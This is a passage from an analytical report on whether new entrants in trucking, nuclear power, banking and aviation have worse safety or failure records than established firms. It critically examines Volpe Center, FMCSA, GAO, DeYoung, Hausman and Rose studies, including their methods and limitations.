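| Analysis | Newest for-hire carriers | Oldest for-hire carriers | Excess among the newest | Excess, all types of carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and Fanara, 1988 | 0.81 (about 3 years or less) | 0.55 (over 6 years) | 47% | not studied |
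| Volpe Center, 1995 | 0.556 (first year) | 0.425 (over 10 years) | 31% | 23% |
| Volpe Center, 1998, per million miles | 0.777 (second year) | 0.660 (over 8 years) | 18% | 13% |
| Volpe Center, 1998, per 100 trucks | 4.42 (registered 1993–95) | 3.69 (registered 1986 or earlier) | 20% | −7% |

Among for-hire carriers, the newest group had more crashes than the oldest in all four analyses. The gap narrowed after the 1980s, but the carrier age groups, the definition of a crash and the measure of exposure also changed, so the narrowing may not be real.

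The 1998 study also left out carriers in their first year, the ones most likely to show an effect of newness. The Volpe Center excluded them because inspectors recorded a young carrier's estimated mileage for a full year but only the crashes it had had so far, which made its crash rate look too low. For example, a company that expects to drive 100,000 miles a year and has one crash in its first six months would be recorded at 10 crashes per million miles, but it has driven only 50,000 miles, so its real rate is 20. The center's 1995 study included first-year carriers, apparently with the same kind of mileage figures, so its first-year rate of 0.505 is probably too low.

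Another weakness was that the Volpe Center measured a carrier's age from the date its registration reached the federal database. When it surveyed carriers that had joined the database in the summer of 1996, it found that private carriers in particular often registered long after they had started operating. Many were contractors, manufacturers or retailers that did not think of themselves as trucking companies. Some of the "new" carriers in the data were therefore old ones, which makes the new group look more like the established group than it was. Late registration may be why the pattern is clearer among for-hire carriers, which tended to register sooner.

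The age groups could also mislead. The Volpe Center calculated a rate for each year of age, then merged neighbouring years with similar rates, which leaves an unusual year in a group of its own. The highest rate in the 1998 table is for carriers between five and six years old, a single-year group, and it may be a chance fluctuation in an otherwise gentle decline.

Violations of the safety rules were more clearly related to a carrier's age. The Volpe Center counted "acute" violations, which it defined as those so serious and avoidable that even one shows a lack of effective safety management. For rules about drivers, carriers less than two years old had 9.8 acute violations per 1,000 drivers, and the number fell steadily to 2.1 for carriers over ten years old. For rules about how a company manages safety, the number fell from 128.8 in the first year to 3.3 after eight years, a 39-fold difference.

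Much of that 39-fold difference probably comes from company size. A company that lacks a required programme commits one violation, whether it has one driver or 500. The rate per 1,000 drivers is then 1,000 violations at the one-driver company and 2 at the large one. New carriers are mostly very small, so this measure would make them look far worse than older companies even if they neglected the rules just as often. This problem affects violations of driver rules less, and the difference there is nearly fivefold.

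### Nearly half of the new carriers that had crashed twice

In 2000 the newly formed Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) published a study that seemed to settle whether new trucking companies had worse crash records than experienced ones. Wright (2000), in *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat*, counted a carrier as new for its first two years on the register. He compared new and experienced carriers using SafeStat, the system FMCSA used to score carriers and choose which to review. SafeStat ranked carriers by crash rate and marked the worst quarter as deficient. That quarter included 47.7% of new carriers and 23.7% of experienced ones. Wright thought earlier studies had missed the difference because their data were limited and they lacked a tool like SafeStat.

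However, SafeStat gave an accident score only to carriers that had had at least two crashes, so Wright's 47.7% is a share of the new carriers with two or more crashes and leaves out most carriers. His tables list 6,455 carriers that were deficient in two or more of SafeStat's four areas, and another 2,472 that were deficient only for accidents. At most 8,927 of the 508,638 registered carriers can therefore have been in the worst group for accidents. If the 47.7% applied to all 90,500 new carriers, that group would have included about 43,000 of them.

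The two-crash rule also works against small companies. If a company's only truck travels 100,000 miles a year and has two crashes in two and a half years, the longest period SafeStat covered, the company has 8 crashes per million miles, more than ten times the average rate in the 1998 study. A company with 100 such trucks would need 200 crashes in that time to have the same rate. Small companies rarely have two crashes, but those that do will have very high rates. Most of Wright's new carriers had only one or two trucks, so their size could largely explain why a higher share of them were in the worst group.

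The main change between 1998 and 2000 was in the method. The Volpe Center had pooled the crashes and miles of all reviewed carriers of a given age, while Wright compared the rankings of individual carriers that had already crashed twice, so his result does not overturn the earlier one. The Volpe Center concluded in its *Background* report that the research as a whole showed learning curves in both compliance and crashes. Its evidence was good for compliance but weak for crashes.

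Wright's findings from roadside inspections are more convincing because they are rates per inspection and include carriers that have not crashed. Almost 52% of new carriers ranked in the worst quarter for serious driver violations, compared with about 25% of experienced ones. The gap was much smaller for vehicle condition, at 34% against 27%, and it nearly vanished among Mexican carriers (58.7% of new and 58.9% of experienced) and Canadian carriers (8.6% and 7.0%). On that measure, a carrier's home country mattered far more than how long it had been registered in the United States, perhaps because many of the new foreign carriers had run trucks at home for years.

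New trucking companies also received less attention from the regulator than established ones, the reverse of what GAO found for large new airlines. In the two years to September 1999, federal staff reviewed about 1.2% of new carriers and 3.4% of experienced ones. SafeStat, the system that directed the reviews, scored carriers on their records, so it tended to pass over newcomers, which had little or no record. Closer scrutiny from headquarters therefore doesn't explain the extra violations that inspectors found among newcomers, although roadside officers may still have picked out unfamiliar trucks.

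Corsi (2012) still listed the safety of new carriers as a continuing issue, 25 years after he had named the learning curve. In the same slides, he treated the fall in truck crash rates since deregulation as documented. Traynor and McCarthy, in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, also concluded from accident data that deregulation had not made the roads less safe and might have made them safer. As with airlines, safety improved overall, though new carriers may have been less safe than established ones.

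### Shares of crashes and rates of crashes

In 1999 Congress told the Department of Transportation to give every new carrier a safety audit within its first 18 months (FMCSA, *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress*, 2017). FMCSA built a monitoring programme for new entrants around that audit and has since published several figures on new carriers that are easy to misread.

FMCSA statistician Dan Burrill presented one set of figures in a talk reported in FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*. Carriers that entered the industry in 2018 were involved in about 1.3% of all large truck and bus crashes that year and about 3.5% in 2021. These are shares of crashes, not the rates in the headline, because they don't account for how much the carriers drove. Companies that join at a steady pace through a year operate for half of it on average, so if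 nothing else changed, a full year on the road would double their share to about 2.6%. Growing fleets could easily account for the rest of the increase, but so could a real rise in risk, and the figures cannot separate the two.

New entrants' share of fatal truck and bus crashes rose from 4.6% in 2017 to 7.4% in 2022. *New Entrant Training and Testing* (Stowe, 2024), slides for an FMCSA research forum, reports that the 2022 crashes killed 494 people. According to Burrill's talk, new registrations averaged 8,500 a month in 2019 and 17,000 a month in 2021, and most of the additional companies had a single truck. New entrants' share of fatal crashes rose by about 40% between 2019 and 2022, less than the growth in the number of companies joining, so each new company may have been no more dangerous than before. A FreightWaves article on the talk, *Crash data involving new truck, bus drivers getting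 worse*, attributed the deaths to crashes with newly licensed drivers, but FMCSA's data are about new companies, which can employ drivers with decades of experience.

Stowe also presented a comparison that does include exposure. In December 2023 FMCSA updated an analysis of carriers that had completed the new-entrant programme between 2015 and 2020. It compared their crashes in the next 24 months with those of randomly chosen established carriers of similar size:

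| | Programme graduates | Established carriers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes per 100 trucks or buses | 8.64 | 4.26 | 2.0 |
| Fatal crashes per 100 trucks or buses | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.9 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The slide lists 174,247 graduates and 696,988 established carriers, exactly four times as many, so FMCSA probably chose four established carriers for each graduate. If every graduate had at least one vehicle, the graduates had more than 450 fatal crashes, compared with about 240 at the established carriers' rate. None of the airline studies had more than five fatal accidents among the newcomers.

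Matching companies by size addresses an objection that applies to most of the earlier work. Goettee, Spiegel and colleagues, reporting on a trial of training for new carriers in Montana, suggested that new carriers may perform poorly because they are very small and short of resources. Size clearly matters in trucking. FreightWaves' *FMCSA crash data highlights growing safety concerns* (2025), a later analysis of the agency's records, found much higher crash rates per driver in midsize fleets than in larger ones, although it did not sort companies by age. In Stowe's comparison, the two groups have fleets of similar size, and the newer companies still crash twice as often.

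The graduates are also a favourable sample of newcomers. They had survived about 18 months and passed a safety audit, so the comparison leaves out companies that closed or failed the audit, as well as every carrier's first 18 months of operation. Both omissions probably make the newcomers look safer, and the true gap for companies in their first year may be larger than twofold.

However, the analysis measures crashes per vehicle, not per mile. If new companies drive each truck more miles, perhaps because they have loans to repay, they will have more crashes per truck without being any more dangerous per mile. Out-of-date registration records could also inflate their rate. The Volpe Center warned in 1998 that the number of trucks on file often dated from a company's original registration, so a company that had grown from two trucks to five would have its crashes divided by two instead of five.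 The control group's rate may be too low. Wright noted that an unknown share of registered carriers, especially older ones, had stopped operating, and their trucks would add to the vehicle count but not to the crashes. Stowe does not mention whether FMCSA removed inactive companies. These effects could explain some of the twofold gap, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of risk per mile.

Together with the studies from 1988 to 1998, this is fairly good evidence that new trucking companies have more crashes than established ones. How many more is much less certain. New companies had about a tenth more crashes per mile in the 1998 data, and twice as many per truck in the latest data. The per-mile figures come from carriers that inspectors had chosen to review. FMCSA's latest comparison covers a far larger group, but the number of trucks is a weaker measure of exposure than miles driven.

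### Chameleon carriers

Some trucking companies that register as new are chameleon carriers, existing companies that take on a new identity to escape their old record, often after safety violations or fines. They count as newcomers in the statistics even if they have the same owner, trucks and drivers as before. Their later crashes then count against new carriers, and the established group loses some of its worst members. This widens the measured safety gap between the two groups even if no company's driving has changed.

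FMCSA did not know how many chameleons there were. To find out for certain, it would have had to investigate tens of thousands of applicants a year and, for some of them, complete a legal process. GAO therefore counted applicants that resembled chameleons (*Motor Carrier Safety*, 2012). These were applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier carrier that had a motive for hiding, such as a history of violations. GAO found 759 for 2005 and 1,136 for 2010.

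Of the applicants with chameleon attributes, 18% were involved in a severe crash, compared with 6% of the other new applicants. Truckinginfo's *FMCSA urged to step up effort against reincarnated carriers* reports GAO's estimate of the toll, 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries from 2005 through 2010. The percentages are not adjusted for how much each company drove. A chameleon may start with a working fleet, while a real newcomer often starts with one truck, so some of the threefold difference may reflect more driving. Some of the 1,136 applicants GAO identified as suspected chameleons were presumably legitimate, such as a relative taking over a family business at the same address, and its method would have missed chameleons that changed all their details.

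Chameleons are too few to explain the poor record of new carriers overall. If 40,000 companies applied in 2010, roughly the number of US carriers that Wright found joining the register each year in the late 1990s, the 1,136 suspects would be about 3% of them. If 18% of the suspects and 6% of the rest had severe crashes, the share for all applicants would be about 6.3%, and removing every suspect would lower it only to 6.0%. Chameleons could explain a twofold gap only if GAO had missed most of them.

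Companies that re-register under a new name matter more when a regulator is judging a single applicant, because an applicant with a clean record may have a bad one under another name. At the time of GAO's study, FMCSA checked for this only among bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of applicants. It extended the check to all new carriers in February 2016. This cost little because the check used data the agency already held. Companies take about 18 months to graduate from the new-entrant programme, so many of those in the first part of Stowe's sample had registered before the change.

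### Nuclear operators

Nuclear power is difficult to enter and has few companies to compare. Serious accidents are so rare that researchers count lesser events, usually initiating events, which are unplanned emergency shutdowns of reactors.

When US states began to deregulate electricity in the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, wanted to know how this might affect safety. Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001), in the NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, looked for lessons in US airlines, US railways and British nuclear power. They concluded that economic deregulation was compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also makes a company more productive. But they found harmful effects in all three industries, most notably from financial pressure, mergers that damaged safety culture, greater use of contractors and staff cuts.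 GAO also worried about shaky finances and contracting out at new airlines, which suggests that some of the dangers associated with newcomers can arise in established companies under strain.

Utilities with regulated prices then sold about half of US commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design. She measured the change in safety at the reactors that were sold and subtracted the change over the same period at those that were not. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a general improvement in operating practice, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

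Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary for the LSE (2014), she counted initiating events, fires and the more serious enforcement actions by the regulator. She described the estimates as noisy, because unsafe events are infrequent, but said they held up when she changed the details of the model. The improvement is plausible because a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, which gives a producer that depends on market prices a strong reason to prevent one. Electricity generation at the sold reactors also increased.

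Later work has weakened the result. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it identified as errors of method and data in studies of initiating events, and the effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant. The effect was not significant without the data from 2008 and 2009, or with only the data from before 2008. An effect that depends on two years of data is not firm evidence that new owners made reactors safer. Neither analysis found the feared decline in safety, though with so few events a small decline would be hard to detect.

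Hausman compared sold reactors with unsold ones, but a reactor's new owner can have years of experience in the industry, so her results cannot show whether a company running its first reactor has more shutdowns than an experienced operator. They also cannot show whether a reactor is less reliable in its first years than later, because the reactors were old enough to have settled into operation.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that had waited longer for their operating licence went on to have lower rates of reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other characteristics. If regulators had simply spent longer on the weaker applications and approved them unchanged, the reactors with longer reviews should have had more events, so it's possible that the reviews found and fixed real problems. Some of the delay also came from outside the applicant's control. Where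 state involvement in licensing was one standard deviation higher, the licence took 9% longer. But reactors with longer reviews may have differed in ways that the controls did not capture, so the correlation does not show that a longer review would make the next reactor safer.

### Injuries at young firms

The trucking studies are also a limited guide to whether young firms are more dangerous places to work. They count road crashes, whoever is hurt, and leave out injuries in workshops and loading bays. Comparing workplace safety by firm age would require data on employee injuries per hour worked, for firms of similar size in the same trade. If building firms open and close more often than accountancy firms, for example, new firms as a group will have a higher injury rate even when new building firms are as safe as old ones.

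It would also have to separate new firms from new workers, since old firms hire beginners too and a new firm can start with an experienced crew. A higher injury rate at young firms might come from inexperienced staff, whom a regulator could require any firm to train, or from something about the firm itself, which would be a better reason to treat new firms differently.

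## Newly chartered banks

Banking is the industry in which researchers can best follow newcomers year by year, because regulators date every failure and collect detailed accounts from every bank. A new bank needs a licence, called a charter, and regulators often call a newly chartered bank a de novo bank. One study includes about 380 failures among new banks alone. Unlike a plane or truck crash, a bank failure causes financial losses rather than deaths. Much of the loss falls on the deposit insurer, which repays customers when a bank cannot. In the United States that insurer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Bank data can therefore show how the risk of serious failure changes as a company ages, but not whether newcomers physically hurt people more often.

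### Hazard rates and banks that never fail

The hazard rate is the chance that a bank fails in the next period, given that it has survived so far. In a group of 100 banks that open together, 80 might be left at the start of the sixth year. If 4 of those fail during the year, the hazard rate for that year is 4 divided by 80, or 5%. Dividing by the original 100 would understate the risk to the banks that remain.

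Many banks disappear because another bank buys them, and nobody can know whether they would have failed. Others are still open when the study ends. A standard duration model, which estimates how long it takes for an event to happen, assumes that all of these banks would eventually fail. A split-population duration model instead estimates the chance that a bank will ever fail and, for the banks that will, when they fail. Schmidt and Witte developed the method in the 1980s to predict reoffending, since some offenders never commit another crime.

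DeYoung (2000), in *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?*, applied the method to American banks. Leaving aside banks that are bought, his model implies that

share of banks that have failed by quarter *t* = δ × (λ*t*)^*k* / (1 + (λ*t*)^*k*)

Here δ is the chance that a bank ever fails, 1/λ is the number of quarters by which half of the failing banks have failed, and *k* sets how tightly the failures cluster around that point. DeYoung estimated δ at 29% for new banks and 11% for established ones. The halfway point was 27 quarters for new banks and 26 for established ones, but new banks' failures clustered more tightly around it, with a *k* of 4.7 compared with 2.7. New banks that failed therefore rarely did so in the first few years, and most failed within a fairly short stretch after that.

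### New and established banks over 14 years

DeYoung, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared 1,664 banks that opened between 1980 and 1985 with 2,047 small banks at least 20 years old in the same cities and rural counties. He tracked each group for about 14 years, a period that included a wave of bank failures that peaked in 1988 and 1989. A bank counted as failed if its regulator declared it insolvent, if it needed official help to avoid insolvency, or if another bank bought it soon after its net worth fell below 1% of its assets.

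| Outcome | New banks | Established banks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 23% | 8% |
| Bought by another bank | 46% | 39% |
| Still open at the end | 31% | 52% |

New banks failed nearly three times as often as established banks. Part of that gap may be a selection effect, because DeYoung included an established bank only if its capital was at least 6% of its assets, which excluded some of the weakest ones.

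DeYoung found that new banks were at first less likely to fail than established banks. After four to five years they were about equally likely to fail, and after about eight years they were twice as likely. The gap then narrowed as the surviving new banks matured.

These comparisons need care, because the hazard rates behind them apply only to banks that will eventually fail. At their peak, in the ninth year, 10% of such new banks that were still open failed each quarter. A regulator looking at a new bank doesn't know whether it is one of these, so the more useful figure is the hazard rate among all new banks. It can be calculated from DeYoung's estimates:

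| Years since the start | Banks that eventually fail: new | Banks that eventually fail: established | All banks: new | All banks: established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.23% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 1.10% | 0.34% |
| 7 | 8.7% | 5.2% | 1.45% | 0.28% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.85% | 0.19% |
| 14 | 8.0% | 4.2% | 0.11% | 0.06% |

All figures are chances of failing per quarter, and years for established banks are counted from the start of the study. Among all banks, new banks became as likely to fail as established ones after three years instead of five. They were about three times as likely to fail by the fifth year and about five times as likely by the seventh. The gap is wider than DeYoung's "twice as likely" because new banks were also far more likely to belong to the group that eventually fails. His raw totals support this. If new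 banks failed nearly three times as often over the whole period but less often in the first few years, they must have failed more than three times as often in some later years.

DeYoung's earlier paper, *Birth, growth, and life or death of newly chartered banks*, used a simpler calculation for 303 banks that opened in 1985. For each year, it divided the number of failures by the number of banks still open, with a small adjustment for those bought during the year. The new banks' failure rate started at zero, passed the established banks' rate after the third year and stayed well above it until the eighth, which supports the three-year crossing. The comparison group was less suitable than the later one. Of the new banks, 79% were in urban areas and 33% were in Texas, Louisiana or Oklahoma, where an oil and property slump ruined many banks, compared with 19% and 11% of the established banks.

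In that article, DeYoung gives the new banks' peak failure rate as about 1.2% a year, which is hard to reconcile with his count of 50 failures among 303 banks in 14 years. If the rate had been 1.2% in every year and no bank had left, there would have been 51 failures, but the rate began at zero and other banks bought 144 of the 303. The 1.2% is probably a quarterly rate, which would be close to the 1.45% in the table.

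### How new banks use up their capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with a lot of capital can lose money for years without failing. New banks start with plenty because regulators won't grant a charter without it. At the end of their first year, the new banks in DeYoung's larger study had capital averaging 15% of assets, compared with 9% at established banks. They also had fewer problem loans (0.5% of assets against 1.25%). A new bank's loans are what bankers call unseasoned, meaning that the borrowers looked sound when they got their loans a few months earlier and few have had time to get into trouble.

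But the new banks were losing money, at an annual rate of 0.7% of their assets, while the established banks earned 1.1%. The new banks' assets had also grown by an average of 186% over the year, compared with 11% at established banks. Suppose a bank's founders put in $10 million, it loses $1 million in its first two years, and its assets reach $100 million by the end of the third. Its capital is then 9% of its assets, about the same as at an established bank, even though it has not yet shown that it can earn a steady profit.

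The real banks in DeYoung's data followed much the same path. Their capital fell to the level of established banks after three to five years and their problem loans rose to that level after three to four, but their profits took about a decade to catch up. In the years between, a new bank had no more protection against losses than an established one and was less able to cover them from profits.

DeYoung's earlier article combines these changes in a single number, the Z-score. It adds a group's typical profit to its capital, both as shares of assets, and divides by the standard deviation of profit, a measure of how widely profits vary. The result is the number of standard deviations by which profit would have to fall to wipe out the capital, so a lower score means a riskier bank. He calculated it for banks observed between 1988 and 1994:

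| Age of bank | Capital, % of assets | Profit, % of assets | Spread of profit (standard deviation) | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 12.3 | 0.06 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 3 to 5 years | 8.1 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 6 to 10 years | 7.6 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 11 to 14 years | 8.0 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Over 14 years | 8.7 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

Between the youngest group and the next, the typical profit rose from almost nothing to 0.5% of assets, yet the Z-score halved because the banks had a third less capital and their profits varied more. Judged by profits alone, the banks would have appeared to be getting safer as they became riskier. The Z-score does not reproduce the whole pattern, since it ranks the youngest banks as riskier than established ones. It does not account for how new their loans are, and it measures how profits differ between banks, not how one bank's profits change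 over time.

If new banks fail because they run through their capital, those that start with less should fail more often. DeYoung's larger study found that new banks with little capital at the end of their first year were significantly more likely to fail in the long run, whereas capital did not predict failure among established banks. Low profits, problem loans and a high share of assets in loans also predicted failure among the new banks. Of the characteristics DeYoung tested, 10 of 17 were significant for new banks, compared with 4 of 15 for established ones. He suggested that failures are easier to predict among new banks because these banks resemble one another more. He fitted his model to banks whose fate he already knew, so its ability to predict later failures is untested.

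### The effect of opening just before a downturn

A new bank's risk also depended on its age when the economy worsened. DeYoung divided the new banks into three groups by opening date and estimated a separate hazard curve for each. The peaks below are quarterly hazard rates among banks that eventually fail.

| Opened | Number of banks | Peak hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 394 | about 5% |
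| 1982–83 | 617 | 10% |
| 1984–85 | 653 | 14% |

The established banks' curves peaked at between 5% and 7%, whichever years DeYoung used. Banks that opened in 1980 or 1981 were about seven years old when the failure wave peaked, and they fared much as the established banks did. Those that opened in 1984 or 1985 were three to five years old when the wave came, and their starting capital was running low. DeYoung concluded that by about age seven, a typical new bank was no more fragile than a small established one. That conclusion rests mainly on the 394 banks in the oldest group, which differed from the others both in when they opened and in how old they were when the failures came.

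The difference between groups may be less regular than the three peaks suggest. Of the 303 banks from 1985 that DeYoung studied separately, 16.5% failed, compared with 23% of all banks that opened in 1980–85. If banks from 1984 and 1985 together did worse than average, either those from 1984 did very badly or the two studies counted failures slightly differently.

The effects of age and the economy are hard to separate in these data, because the established banks' hazard rates also rose and fell with the failure wave. To check whether the underlying pattern held outside the 1980s, DeYoung looked at the accounts of 405 banks that opened between 1994 and 1999. Their capital, growth and profits followed similar paths, although the oldest was less than six years old and none had been through a severe downturn.

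### The crisis of 2008

That downturn came in 2008, and two US agencies studied how recently chartered banks fared in it. *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom 2016), an FDIC staff paper, identified 1,042 community banks (small local lenders) chartered from 2000 through 2008. It excluded converted institutions such as former credit unions, which brought existing customers with them. By September 2014, 133 of the new banks had failed, or 12.8%, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. Because these shares cover the whole period, the ratio of 2.6 is an average and does not show how the gap changed with age. Lee and Yom estimated hazard models only for the new banks, to find out which of them failed.

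The number of failures leaves out some troubled banks. Regulators rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). All 133 failed banks had a 5 at their last examination. Of the 195 new banks that merged into others, 12 also had a 5 and another 22 had a 4. Some of these banks might have failed if they had not found a buyer.

The failed banks were a little over seven years old on average (29 quarters), close to the dangerous age in DeYoung's data. This is weak support for the life cycle, because the average bank in the group opened in 2004 and failures rose sharply from 2009 to 2011. The failed banks would have averaged six or seven years old even if age had no effect on their risk.

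Five years before failure, when they were typically about two years old, the failed banks had a higher median profit than the new banks that survived or merged. Their finances began to deteriorate only about three years before failure. On average, loans to builders and property developers made up 19.5% of their assets, compared with 9.5% at the survivors. Such lending is profitable while property prices rise, so for a time the new banks taking the most risk had the best results.

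The failures also clustered by place. Georgia alone had 42 of the 133, and 38% of its new banks failed. The rate was 22% across the South Atlantic states, compared with 2% in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee. Lee and Yom compared new banks with established banks of similar size in metropolitan areas but did not match them by region, whereas DeYoung matched his by local market. Some of the 2.6-fold difference may therefore come from where new banks opened. Clustering also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, as it did for airline incidents.

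In *Recent De Novo Bank Failures*, Whalen (2012) studied an earlier group of new banks for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks. Of 1,015 banks that opened between mid-1996 and early 2003, 59 (5.8%) had failed by mid-2010, less than half the rate in the FDIC's group. The lower rate fits DeYoung's finding that extra years before a downturn help new banks survive it, since these banks had been open for at least five years when the failures began in 2008. However, the two groups overlap, and Whalen stopped counting before the failure wave was over.

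Whalen also found that, among banks with similar finances and local economies, the odds of failing in a given quarter roughly doubled when a bank's age doubled. He did not find the later decline that DeYoung had seen, but his banks were oldest in 2008–10, when failures were most common, so his estimate partly reflects the crisis. He did not follow any established banks, but he did report that 74 of the 271 commercial banks that failed from 2008 through 2010, or 27%, were less than ten years old. Judging by Lee and Yom's figures, banks that opened after 1999 were perhaps one in seven community banks in 2008, so young banks seem to have failed at a little over twice the rate of older ones.

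As with the new airlines, the higher risk of new banks added relatively little to national losses, because the banks were small. Lee and Yom estimate that the 133 failures cost the FDIC $8.9 billion. New banks accounted for 27% of all failures from 2008 through 2015 but only 14.3% of the cost. A failed new bank cost about $67 million on average, less than half the average for other failed banks. The failure of one large lender, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion.

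### Other countries and later banks

DeYoung cites a study by Santarelli of Italian financial companies that started in 1989 and 1990. Large start-ups were less likely to exit early than small ones, and new banks less likely than other new financial companies. These results fit the idea that starting capital protects newcomers, but the study compares newcomers only with each other, not with established banks.

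New American banks became rare after the crisis. National Law Review's *De Novo Bank Formation* (2016) reports eight new community bank charters from 2011 to October 2016. Even if each bank had the same 12.8% chance of failing as those in the FDIC's group, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all eight survived, so eight banks are too few to tell whether new banks had become safer.

Chartering was only beginning to recover in 2016. A bank that opened in 2017 is about nine years old in 2026, and one that opened in 2021 is about five. If the pattern of the 1980s still holds, many of the banks that opened after 2016 are in their riskiest years now or have yet to reach them. A low number of failures so far would therefore be only limited evidence that they are safer than earlier new banks.

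### Three clean years

DeYoung's estimates can show how much a regulator could have learned from a new bank's first few years. If no bank had been bought, about 0.6% of the new banks would have failed in their first three years, compared with 1.2% of established banks over the same period. Of the banks still open after three years, about 19% of the new ones and 6% of the established ones would have failed in the next five.

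A regulator in the early 1980s who extrapolated from the new banks' record would have badly underestimated their later failures. A failure rate of 0.6% over three years is 0.2% a year, which implies that about 1% would fail in the next five years. The actual figure was about nineteen times as high. Data on more banks would not have corrected the estimate, because the rule of three and similar calculations assume a constant chance of failure, and new banks' chance of failure rose steeply once their starting capital ran down. The economic downturn made the rise steeper, but established banks went through the same downturn and their chance of failure rose much less.

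The FDIC extended its stricter supervision of new banks from three years to seven in August 2009 and returned it to three in 2016, according to American Banker's *FDIC sees tentative signs of de novo interest*. In DeYoung's data, new banks became more likely to fail than established ones at about three years old.

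## Why newcomers' records differ

New banks usually failed several years after opening, because their starting capital took that long to run out. Researchers have suggested that new airlines and trucking companies might also have worse records than incumbents because they lack experience, outgrow their management, run short of money or do more dangerous work. The difference may instead come from which firms enter and leave the industry, or from how closely inspectors watch newcomers. Licensing rules that require more training or limit a firm's growth would not close a gap that exists only because inspectors visit newcomers more often.

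### Inexperience

If inexperience causes accidents, a firm's risk should fall as it gains practice. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines over 1957–86. She measured experience as the number of miles an airline had flown on scheduled interstate services since 1954. Her model has the form

expected accidents = departures × *e*^(*a* × experience + *b* × profit margin + other terms)

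The other terms control for an airline's flight length, its share of international flights, flying in Alaska and the calendar year. Because experience is in the exponent, each extra billion miles of experience changes the accident rate by the same percentage.

An airline that had flown a billion more miles had about 22% fewer fatal accidents per departure (*a* = −0.244). For all accidents, the reduction was only 4%, which could easily be chance. It almost vanished when Rose gave each airline its own baseline, comparing it only with itself in other years. She reports no such check for fatal accidents, so the 22% may come from lasting differences between airlines rather than from learning.

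Even at face value, the estimate explains only part of the newcomers' excess. In the 1980s the airlines in these data had about 2 billion miles of experience on average, and a newcomer with none would have had about 65% more fatal accidents than an average airline. Given the margin of error on *a*, that figure could be anywhere from 2% to 170%. The gap in experience would have to be about 10 billion miles to produce the twelvefold difference in death risk that Barnett and Higgins found.

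Rose's measure is also too coarse to pick up what an airline learns in its first few years. People Express's 523,000 flights add up to about 0.3 billion miles at the average flight length in her data, and that much experience would cut fatal accidents by only 7%. She had no data on flights within a single state and did not count charters, so she treated Air Florida and World Airways as starting with no experience, despite their earlier flying.

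Experience had a stronger link to incidents. In data for 1981–86, an extra 2.5 billion miles of experience was associated with 63% fewer incident reports per departure, even with a separate baseline for each airline. But the largest airlines gained miles fastest in those years, so the result means that reports fell at large airlines relative to small ones, possibly for reasons other than learning.

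A company's age does not determine how experienced its staff are. After deregulation, demand for pilots rose so quickly that average pilot experience fell considerably, especially at commuter and smaller jet airlines, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study cited in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990). Official investigators partly blamed the 1982 Air Florida crash on weak FAA oversight of how the airline certified its pilots.

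Training and qualification requirements are easy to write into a licence, but it is harder to show that they work. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance at commuter airlines. Rose's 1991 review reports that passenger deaths per boarding on these airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, with most of the improvement in crashes caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. However, the total accident rate of the trunk and local service airlines, which the commuter rules did not cover, fell by 54% between the same periods. Deaths per boarding and total accident rates are different measures, but commuter airlines might have improved a good deal without the new rules.

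### Growth faster than the organisation can absorb

FAA officials told GAO that incidents may rise after a new airline's first year because its fleet grows faster than the rest of the company. If so, incidents should rise some time after an airline opens, and they should also rise at established airlines that expand as quickly. The timing of the incidents fits the first prediction. These data don't test the second, because GAO grouped airlines by age and did not compare their growth rates.

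ValuJet grew from 2 aircraft to 47 in about two years, doubling its fleet roughly every five months. In October 1994 FAA inspectors found 35 violations, including an aircraft that had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The FAA fined the airline $8,500 for the two most serious. A second detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations, including the lack of a required programme of continuing analysis and surveillance. In February 1996 the FAA began a special review of the airline, and a preliminary report dated 6 May listed 130 findings. The crash came five days later, and in June ValuJet agreed to stop flying. The FAA cited maintenance deficiencies throughout the airline's system and a lack of engineering capability. This is what one would expect of a company that had outgrown its management, but one case cannot show how dangerous fast growth usually is.

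Growth may also explain part of the twelvefold difference of the 1980s. Air Florida was in Higgins's group only because it had grown at least fivefold. Its crash contributed almost half of the newcomers' death risk, so some of the danger she attributed to new airlines may have come from the rapid expansion of an older one.

Growth is probably the easiest of the suggested causes to control through a licence, because a regulator can count aircraft and set a limit. The FAA initially limited ValuJet to nine aircraft when the airline resumed flying in September 1996.

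### Thin finances

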